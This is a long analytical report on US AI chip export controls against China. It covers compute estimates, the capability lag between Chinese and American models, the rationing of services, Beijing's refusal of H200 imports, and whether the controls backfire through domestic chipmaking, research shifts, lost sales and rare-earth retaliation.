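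Epoch AI put the world's total AI compute at 20 million H100-equivalents, which gives Chinese companies about a seventh, including chips they rent. It also estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total, or about 14 million, at the end of 2025. That is five times the Chinese total, or eight times without the rented chips. Some rented chips are counted in both totals because American companies own them.

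In the study's other half, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino ignored chip sales and estimated how much work China's AI systems do. Chatbots, business software, recommendation programs, video generators and surveillance would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Corvino assumed that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, so companies would need 431,000 of them. Training would take 298 million chip-hours a year, about a hundred times DeepSeek's final run for V3, and a pool of 128,000 chips could supply that. The two pools add up to about 560,000. Finally, Corvino assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment:

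560,000 / 0.20 = 2.8 million

At 30% the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

Zakaria and Corvino compared results only after finishing, but their agreement is mostly luck, because Corvino's calculation allows for idle chips twice. The 560,000 already includes idle time, and the 20% is supposed to be the share of all chips that are working. About 271,000 chips are working at an average moment (237,000 serving users and 34,000 training), and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

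The supply count is more reliable, because much of it comes from companies' sales figures. Excluding the rented chips, it puts 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, or 9% of the world's total. Epoch AI reached about 10% from customs records, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria took many of the chip counts from Epoch AI.

### The lag in capability

Epoch AI gets its seven-month average by measuring the lag on every day since 2023. Each day's lag is the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model released so far, with scores within one point treated as equal. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and has been as short as four months. In mid-December 2025, the lag was eight months because no Chinese model had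 yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April.

More recent estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This is a fair proxy for the gap between the countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But part of the apparent fall from seven months to four may come from comparing different groups of models, since an earlier Epoch AI calculation had already put the open-weight lag at only three months.

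The gap in scores has hardly changed. In December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro was nearly nine points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the best Chinese model on the index. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was eight points. American models had been gaining that many points in less time, so the same gap amounted to a lag of fewer months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), gives the shortest recent estimate of the lag, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Moonshot had been offering the model as a service since October, so the lag was less than 64 days when the model first became available.

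Raschka's comparison also includes Amazon, an American company that does not face export controls. Its best open-weight model, Ergo, published on 1 December, was 175 days behind the closed leaders. Amazon is one of the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute, yet Ergo trailed Moonshot's open model by about three months. Amazon may not have been trying to match the leaders with Ergo, but the result shows that plentiful chips do not guarantee a short lag.

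### Kimi K3 on benchmarks and on a network

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, seemed to bring China close to parity in July 2026. It ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's main index and second on a test of long office projects, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

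A week after the launch, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a less flattering comparison, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Each model tried to take over a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models.

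The agencies also asked the models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target's computer. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

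The gap on the network test looks smaller when measured in months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps on the same test, and that its Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22. K3 therefore did about as well in July as the best American models of three to five months earlier. The gap of 11.5 steps is wide mainly because American models improved very quickly that spring.

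The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results. This limit on customers matters for judging who could misuse the models, but switching off the safeguards made the comparison of ability fairer, since K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attacking. The simulated network had no defenders, and ten attempts per model is a small sample.

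DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, shows a similar pattern. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, calculates that it was only 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it was five months behind on short hacking exercises. On the 32-step network, it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even then.

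Small errors add up over a long task, which may explain much of this. If a model has a chance ε of going wrong at each step and cannot recover, it completes T steps with probability

(1 − ε)<sup>T</sup>

A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 97% right score almost the same on single questions, but on a 32-step task the first succeeds 72% of the time and the second 38%. Taboga uses this reasoning to argue that distillation helps less with long tasks. A student model is trained on what the teacher does after correct steps, but gets little training in recovering from its own mistakes. Long trial-and-error training teaches this but takes a great deal of compute, so a chip shortage could also leave a model weak at long tasks. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking than on office work.

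The gap in hacking ability has not closed. AISI estimated it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's October model matched an American model from June on three new simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

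### What published scores leave out

Developers choose which results to publish and can train a model for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are secret. Open models are four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the secret ones. The secret benchmarks may measure harder or different skills, so training for the test may not explain the whole difference.

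SPAR (2026) found that developers report scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers do, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. Comparing Moonshot's own figures with OpenAI's own figures may therefore be fair on average, but comparing Moonshot's figures with an independent test of OpenAI's model would make China's lag look too short.

Part of the American lead is in unreleased models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before release and a Chinese company waits one month, the real lag is two months longer than the gap between their release dates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook K3 within days of K3's release, which led some commentators to infer that American companies keep finished models in reserve. Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. But training a model takes much longer than a few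 days, so Anthropic must have had Opus 5 nearly ready when K3 appeared.

Distillation also shortens the measured lag, because Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of a better American model soon after its release. The lag in test scores therefore does not show how far behind they would be on their own. The lag would probably grow if American companies stopped distillation, even if China's supply of chips stayed the same.

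### What Chinese companies say and do

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years, most plainly when DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's real problem. DeepSeek was more specific in December 2025, when its technical report on V3.2 said that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. This is fairly credible, since engineers were explaining a weakness to other engineers who could check the explanation. But it is also a convenient excuse, and DeepSeek benefits from a reputation for achieving a lot with few resources.

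In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the company had enough good chips to train several more generations of models. In November 2025 Tencent told them it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough chips. Tencent had reason to reassure investors in May, just after Washington had restricted Nvidia's H20, and to blame outsiders in November for missing its spending target. But both statements may be true, because a company can have enough chips to train models but not the many more it needs to serve its customers.

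Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, made the same distinction at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. At the same event Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), said the gap with the United States might be widening. Zhipu had sold shares to the public that week, so Tang had good reason to sound more optimistic, but both speakers work in an industry that benefits when Beijing thinks it needs help.

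Turning away paying customers is stronger evidence than a speech, because it costs the company money.

- February 2025: DeepSeek stops accepting new payments for access to its models for nearly three weeks, saying its servers are overloaded.
- January 2026: Zhipu cuts daily sales of new subscriptions to its programming service to a fifth of their previous level, and raises prices the next month.
- July 2026: Moonshot stops selling new subscriptions within days of releasing K3, because demand exceeds what its computers can serve.

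K3 was also slow. It produced 33 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Fable 5, according to Taboga. K3's enormous size may explain part of that, but a company with spare chips could have made it faster.

Rationing alone does not prove that the controls caused a shortage, because American companies have rationed too. OpenAI limited image generation in March 2025 when its chips could not keep up with demand, even though it could buy any chip on the market. The controls matter more for how long a shortage lasts. An American company can order more of the best chips, while a Chinese one has to wait for Huawei's chips, rent computing power abroad or pay smugglers' prices.

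### Other explanations for the lag

Chips are only one possible reason why China is behind, and most of the alternatives predict a lag of similar size.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What we would expect to see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | Companies ration services and buy smuggled chips at a premium | The lag grows when supply is cut and shrinks when sales resume |
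| Too little money | China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together | Rich companies do better than startups, and permitted chips go unsold |
| Too few top researchers | Many of the best Chinese graduates of the 2010s stayed in America | Chinese laboratories still lag when they rent plenty of good chips abroad |
| A later start | The lag has fallen since its peak of 14 months in 2024 | The lag keeps falling until it disappears |
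| A decision to follow | Copying is cheaper than exploring | Chinese laboratories stop pushing once they get close to the leader |

The effect of having less money is the hardest to separate from the effect of having fewer chips. Epoch AI's revenue figure implies a tenfold gap in income, similar to the gap in compute, so we cannot tell from the size of the lag which of the two is responsible. Each shortage also worsens the other, because a company without enough chips has to turn away customers, and then earns less money to spend on chips.

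Comparing Chinese companies gives a little evidence about what holds them back. Tencent had money for equipment in 2025 that it could not spend, so it was short of chips rather than money. But Moonshot, a startup, has built better open models than Tencent or Alibaba, which are far richer and almost certainly have more chips. Since neither money nor chips explains Moonshot's lead, the remaining explanations are the skill of the researchers and the choices of their managers.

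Chinese companies' later start explains the earliest figures better than the recent ones. They began building chatbots in earnest only after ChatGPT appeared, and needed roughly 14 months to reach the level of GPT-4. The lag in hacking ability was four to seven months in July 2026, and AISI thought it was broadly unchanged by December, although a late starter with no other handicap should have kept catching up.

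Liang, Lin and Tang do not sound as if they have chosen to stay second. But copying could keep the lag short without eliminating it, because a developer cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. Amazon might lag for the same reason.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers will be a better test. By Zakaria's count, rented chips make up more than a third of the compute that Chinese companies use, and many of the data centers that rent them out will need a license by February 2027. If Chinese companies lost all the rented chips, the American advantage would grow from about five to one to about eight to one. Under the simple lag model, this would add about two months to the lag. Larger sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would test the effect of giving Chinese companies more compute. If the lag barely changed in either case, chips would look less important than the developers say.

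### Training a model and serving its users

The controls appear to have hurt Chinese companies more in serving customers than in training models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, took 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 run, 10,000 H100s could do that in about two weeks. China had well over a hundred times as many, so the national supply of chips did not prevent larger runs. But the chips were divided among many companies, which also needed them for experiments and for serving customers.

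Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as K2 Thinking. Under the lag model, a gap that size would put K2 Thinking a year behind, but it was only about seven months behind. More efficient methods and distillation could explain the difference.

ChinaTalk's Corvino took the opposite view in spring 2026, that China might have ample compute for serving users but too few of its best chips for training. Fast growth in demand may have since made that view outdated. If serving grew fivefold in 2026, in line with worldwide growth in token use, it would occupy about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Its share of ChinaTalk's total for the start of the year would rise from less than 10% to over 40%. Chips also need time for repairs, and companies need spare capacity for busy hours, so a surplus could have become a shortage within the year.

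Open weights let Chinese developers get around part of this problem, because foreign companies can run the models on their own chips. On OpenRouter, the closed models of the four leading American companies fell from 62% of use in January 2026 to 23% in July, according to Taboga. Traffic grew almost eightfold in those six months, and the Chinese companies could not have served their share of it so easily from chips in China. But a foreign company that runs a downloaded model usually keeps most of the money.

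### How much of the lag the controls explain

If the United States has five times as much compute as China, the lag model predicts that China will trail by 7.1 months when effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and by 4.9 months when it grows fiftyfold. Researchers have measured lags close to the first figure for 2023 to 2025 and close to the second for 2026. However, the model predicts the same lag whatever caused the fivefold gap, so the effect of the controls depends on how large the gap would have been without them.

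Nvidia's sales give a rough idea. In 2023, when it could still sell China near-copies of its best chips, Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted countries had recently accounted for 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. Suppose China had kept a 22% share of the world's AI compute and the American share had shrunk in proportion, to about 64%. The American advantage would then have been 2.9 to one. Using the actual ratio of five to one,

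added lag = ln(5 / 2.9) / ln 15 = 0.20 years

or about 2.4 months. If rented chips were no use at all, the ratio would be eight to one and the controls would have added about four and a half months. On this estimate, between a third and a half of the predicted lag comes from the controls. The true figure could be lower, because American spending on AI has exploded since 2023 and Chinese companies might not have kept their share even in a free market. It could be higher if a chip shortage also slows research on better methods.

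The effect on serving users is larger, because the number of people a company can serve is roughly proportional to its compute, while a lag depends on the logarithm of compute. With 14% of the world's compute instead of 22%, Chinese companies can do about a third less work at any moment. Counting only the chips inside China, they can do almost 60% less.

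## Whether restrictions strengthen the country they target

The fifth premise of the case for controls is that slowing China is worth the drawbacks. Some critics reject this, arguing that the controls will leave China stronger than free trade would have. They expect Chinese companies to switch to Chinese chips, Chinese researchers to learn to manage with fewer chips, American companies to lose the sales that pay for their research, and Beijing to retaliate. All four have happened to some degree, but controls can have these effects and still leave China weaker than free trade would have.

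### A guaranteed market for Chinese chips

Beijing spent decades urging Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but most preferred better foreign ones. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the export controls changed their minds. A company that may lose its foreign supplier at any time has its own reason to try a local one. Its purchases then fund the local supplier's next product, and the supplier's engineers learn from its complaints what to fix.

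The clearest evidence is in chipmaking machines. Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. Many American toolmakers were still selling more in China each year, but they told CSIS that sales would have grown much faster if Chinese factories had not been deliberately replacing American equipment.

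Kumar and Sahu report in *From Chips to LLMs* that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. That figure can mislead, because it is a share of a market that the controls have shrunk. Suppose a country uses 10 domestic chips and 90 imported ones, and a ban cuts imports to 14. Its self-sufficiency rises from 10% to 42%, even though it makes no more chips than before. China's output has grown a great deal, but the percentage doesn't show by how much.

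The main reply to CSIS is that Beijing was already trying to build a domestic chip industry. It began its largest chip program in 2014 and 2015, seven years before the October 2022 rules, and has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. Chinese factories were meant to supply 70% of the chips China uses by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. The shortfall supports CSIS's view that money alone could not create willing customers, but the program's early start means that China would have kept building the industry if the United States had done nothing.

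The controls also have opposing effects on Huawei, because a ban on Nvidia's chips sends it customers while a ban on the best chipmaking machines limits what it can sell them. CSIS accepts that the machine controls have kept Chinese factories from getting much beyond 7 nanometers, and that Chinese toolmakers' gains probably come mostly from equipment for older chips. Chinese suppliers have therefore replaced foreign ones most where the controls are weakest.

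### Beijing turns down the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the aim was to make Chinese companies dependent on good but second-best American chips so that they would not bother to develop their own. If American restrictions were the main reason China was turning to its own chips, relaxing them should have brought Chinese customers back.

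- January 2026: Beijing tells customs agents to block the H200, and tells companies not to buy it unless they have to.
- May: Washington has approved sales to ten Chinese companies. By the middle of the month none has received a chip.
- July: Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, tells Congress that exports have been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Chinese officials reportedly tell several companies that they may buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should serve their users with Chinese chips.
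- August: The first approved deliveries reach China. Each company's American license reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says most of them must stay outside the mainland.
- November: Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips and does not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

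American officials had meanwhile approved far more chips than China let in. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. BIS approved them within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

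Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, six times the licensed sales Nvidia had just reported. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

If the number is right, Beijing was holding back chips with a third as much computing power as Chinese companies had inside China at the start of the year. In the simple lag model, letting the chips in would have shortened China's lag by less than a month. Companies that serve customers lost much more, and they clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year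 earlier.

Brookings gives four reasons for Beijing's refusal to buy American chips. China wants its own chip industry, expects Washington to change the rules again, can manage without American chips, and cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. The black-market price of those chips counts against the claim that China can manage without them. The expectation of further rule changes is a real harm of American policy, but it came from the reversals. By the time Washington allowed the H20 chip again in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy it.

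Brookings explains the first reason by comparing chips with payment cards. In the early 2000s Beijing refused to license Visa and MasterCard for domestic payments, although their networks were better than that of UnionPay, a Chinese company. MasterCard processed its first domestic payment in China in 2024. No American restriction provoked Beijing to protect UnionPay for those two decades, which weakens the case that export controls are to blame.

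The controls may still have led Beijing to protect Huawei sooner and more firmly. But Beijing now limits imports itself, so repealing the American rules would not give Nvidia its old market back. Beijing's limits also caused some of China's chip shortage in 2026.

Brookings wrote in June that American companies had no prospect of regaining their old dominance of the Chinese AI chip market. It also wrote that they had no share of that market, which is out of date now that H200s have been delivered. In addition, Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission, worth more than $35 billion at list price. Beijing could still block these orders too.

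### Research that needs fewer chips

A shortage of chips might also push researchers to use them more efficiently and to share their work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, the website where most programmers publish code. They counted forks, which are copies that programmers make of other people's projects in order to build on them. The counts covered the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

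Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. That is one extra copy a week for every seven projects, compared with one for every 83. The difference between the two increases is

0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

To account for any general rise in Chinese programming activity, Jin and colleagues calculated the same difference for projects unrelated to language models and subtracted it. This step, called a triple difference, removes anything that affects all Chinese programming equally.

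The study's method of telling the two countries apart has a weakness. GitHub's records often do not show where a user lives, so Jin and colleagues used the time of day, counting every fork up to hour 17 as Chinese and every later one as American. If those hours are in universal time, which GitHub's public records use, the "Chinese" period runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. That is three quarters of the day, and it includes the whole working day in Berlin and the morning in New York. A rise spread evenly around the world and the clock would look three times as large in China as in America. The measured rise was 12 times as large in China, so the method cannot explain the whole difference, but it could inflate it.

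The timing of the events also makes their effect hard to isolate. The comparison week for the October 2022 rule, the week just before it, was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would have picked up afterwards anyway. Zhipu released a new open model ten days after the October 2023 rule, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 one. A popular new model draws copies with or without new controls, and the triple difference cannot remove an effect that is specific to language models. The study shows that Chinese interest in open models rose at about the time of these events, but it is much weaker evidence that the events caused the rise.

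Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research output on subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices grew more than American output, relative to the third quarter of 2022. They counted papers rather than the share of each country's papers that covered these subjects, so the general growth of Chinese AI research would produce some of this gap. A shift toward these subjects is still plausible, given how DeepSeek coped with the H800's slow links, but American companies can use the published methods too.

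More research activity does not necessarily make companies stronger. In 2024, Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in each field over the first two decades of the century. In fields with more separation, Chinese firms took out more patents but were less productive and had lower market values. The measure includes separation from any cause and mostly predates the chip controls, so it cannot isolate the effect of the controls. The findings do suggest that counts of patents, papers or forks will make isolation look better for China than it is.

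### American companies that run Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), these models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months.

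The committees' Republican chairmen compare this to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove it. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build an American alternative.

China's gains are less clear. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, and running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Chinese developers gain reputation and a large group of programmers who know their models. The developers may charge later, since some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

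The investigation also barely addresses whether export controls caused any of this. It attributes the popularity of Chinese models to their price, flexibility and near-leading performance, the lack of a comparable American model, copying from American models, and state support. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies comes closer to a causal link, saying that China spreads open models because it is more limited at the frontier. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers has a reason to let them run its models themselves. But companies that are behind commonly give models away, whatever the reason they are behind. Meta did so with its Llama models even though it had plenty of chips, and Mistral also gave models away.

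### Lost sales and foreign competitors

The best-known estimate of what export controls cost American suppliers comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and other economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It compares American companies whose Chinese customers had come under the controls with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected companies' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total.

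The suppliers also borrowed less from banks, earned lower profits and employed fewer people. Many dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. So the suppliers lost more than the sales the controls banned. However, a fall in share prices reflects investors' expectations, and the study ends before most of the AI boom. The study also does not measure whether the suppliers' research got worse, which the backfire argument depends on.

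Losing sales in China has plainly not left Nvidia short of money for research. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data center computing products in China. Its operating profit was nearly eight times its operating expenses, which include research. As long as customers elsewhere want every chip Nvidia can get made, a lost Chinese sale mostly changes who gets the chip. This would no longer be true if the boom ended, and it is less true for chip toolmakers, some of which depend on China for 40% of their sales.

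Critics of export controls often cite the American rules on satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American engineers helped to work out why. Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles, and from March 1999 American law treated commercial communications satellites as munitions. Manufacturers then needed a State Department license to sell one, even to an ally, or to discuss its technical details with a foreign customer. The French-led company now called Thales Alenia Space began to advertise satellites that Chinese rockets could launch because they contained no parts under American export control. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from around 60% to around 40% over the following years. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the looser Commerce Department rules.

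The law caused only part of that decline. Demand for satellites collapsed after the internet bubble burst in 2000, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. The rule also partly achieved its purpose, because most Western satellites still contained American parts and were not launched on Chinese rockets. Even some satellites advertised as free of controlled parts turned out to contain them.

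In the satellite market, a capable European manufacturer was ready to take the Americans' customers, but nobody outside the United States and China sells AI chips on a comparable scale. The satellite case is a better warning about chipmaking machines, where Japanese and European companies can compete by leaving out American parts, and about online models after the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026.

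### What China won by retaliating

China responded by restricting exports of materials whose supply it dominates. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants. In April 2025 it required export licenses for seven rare earths and magnets containing them.

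The magnet restrictions had by far the greatest effect. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago car factory for a week. In the trade talks that followed, the United States dropped its restriction on chip-design software and later suspended the Affiliates Rule. It also let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, a decision Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked to magnets.

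Each of these concessions undid a rule that was only a few months old. China did not win back EUV machines or Nvidia's best chips. The H200 decision went further and came soon after the same trade talks, but Nvidia had also lobbied for it for months. Beijing then refused most of the chips. The April 2025 controls were also a response to tariffs, so not all the damage from them can be attributed to American chip policy. But retaliation has made Washington more hesitant to add new controls.

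Chinese controls leak in the same way as American ones. In the five months after China's antimony ban, the United States imported nearly as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined. The controls also push the countries they target to develop other sources. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth producer, and to guarantee it a minimum price. Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence since China cut off its rare earths in 2010. It has brought China's share of its supply down from about 90% to about 60%, but this took more than a decade.

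The best statistical evidence that export restrictions can backfire comes from China's restrictions on rare earth exports around 2010. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that industries outside China that used a lot of rare earths afterwards produced more related inventions, became more productive and exported more. Users of rare earths could respond by finding ways to use less of them. Chinese AI developers can also reduce their use of computing power to some extent, but a chip factory without EUV machines has fewer alternatives.

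### How the balance changes with time

| Claim | Evidence so far | Likely change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyers have turned to Chinese chips and machines | Strong, though Beijing's subsidies and import limits share the responsibility | Grows as the products improve |
| Controls have pushed Chinese researchers towards efficient, open methods | An association with several other possible causes | The methods last, but both sides can use them |
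| Lost sales have weakened American research | Good evidence of losses, none of weaker AI chip research | Grows if demand for AI chips falls |
| Retaliation wins concessions | Strong for recent rules, weak for the main controls | Shrinks as other countries open mines and refineries |
| China will end up stronger than under free trade | No direct evidence | Possible only after some years |

The last claim depends on whether faster growth can make up for a smaller supply. On the rough estimate in the previous section, Chinese companies have 14% of the world's AI compute and would have had 22% without the controls. Suppose the controls make their supply grow h times as fast each year as it would have under free trade. They catch up with the free-trade level after

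t = ln(22 / 14) / ln h years

If the controls raise yearly growth by 5% (h = 1.05), this takes just over nine years. At 10% it takes just under five years, and at 20% it takes two and a half.

China would pass that point only if its own chip production grew faster than the imports it gave up would have, which is roughly as fast as Nvidia's sales. That has not happened yet. Even in McGuire's generous forecast, Huawei's output shrinks relative to Nvidia's until at least 2027.
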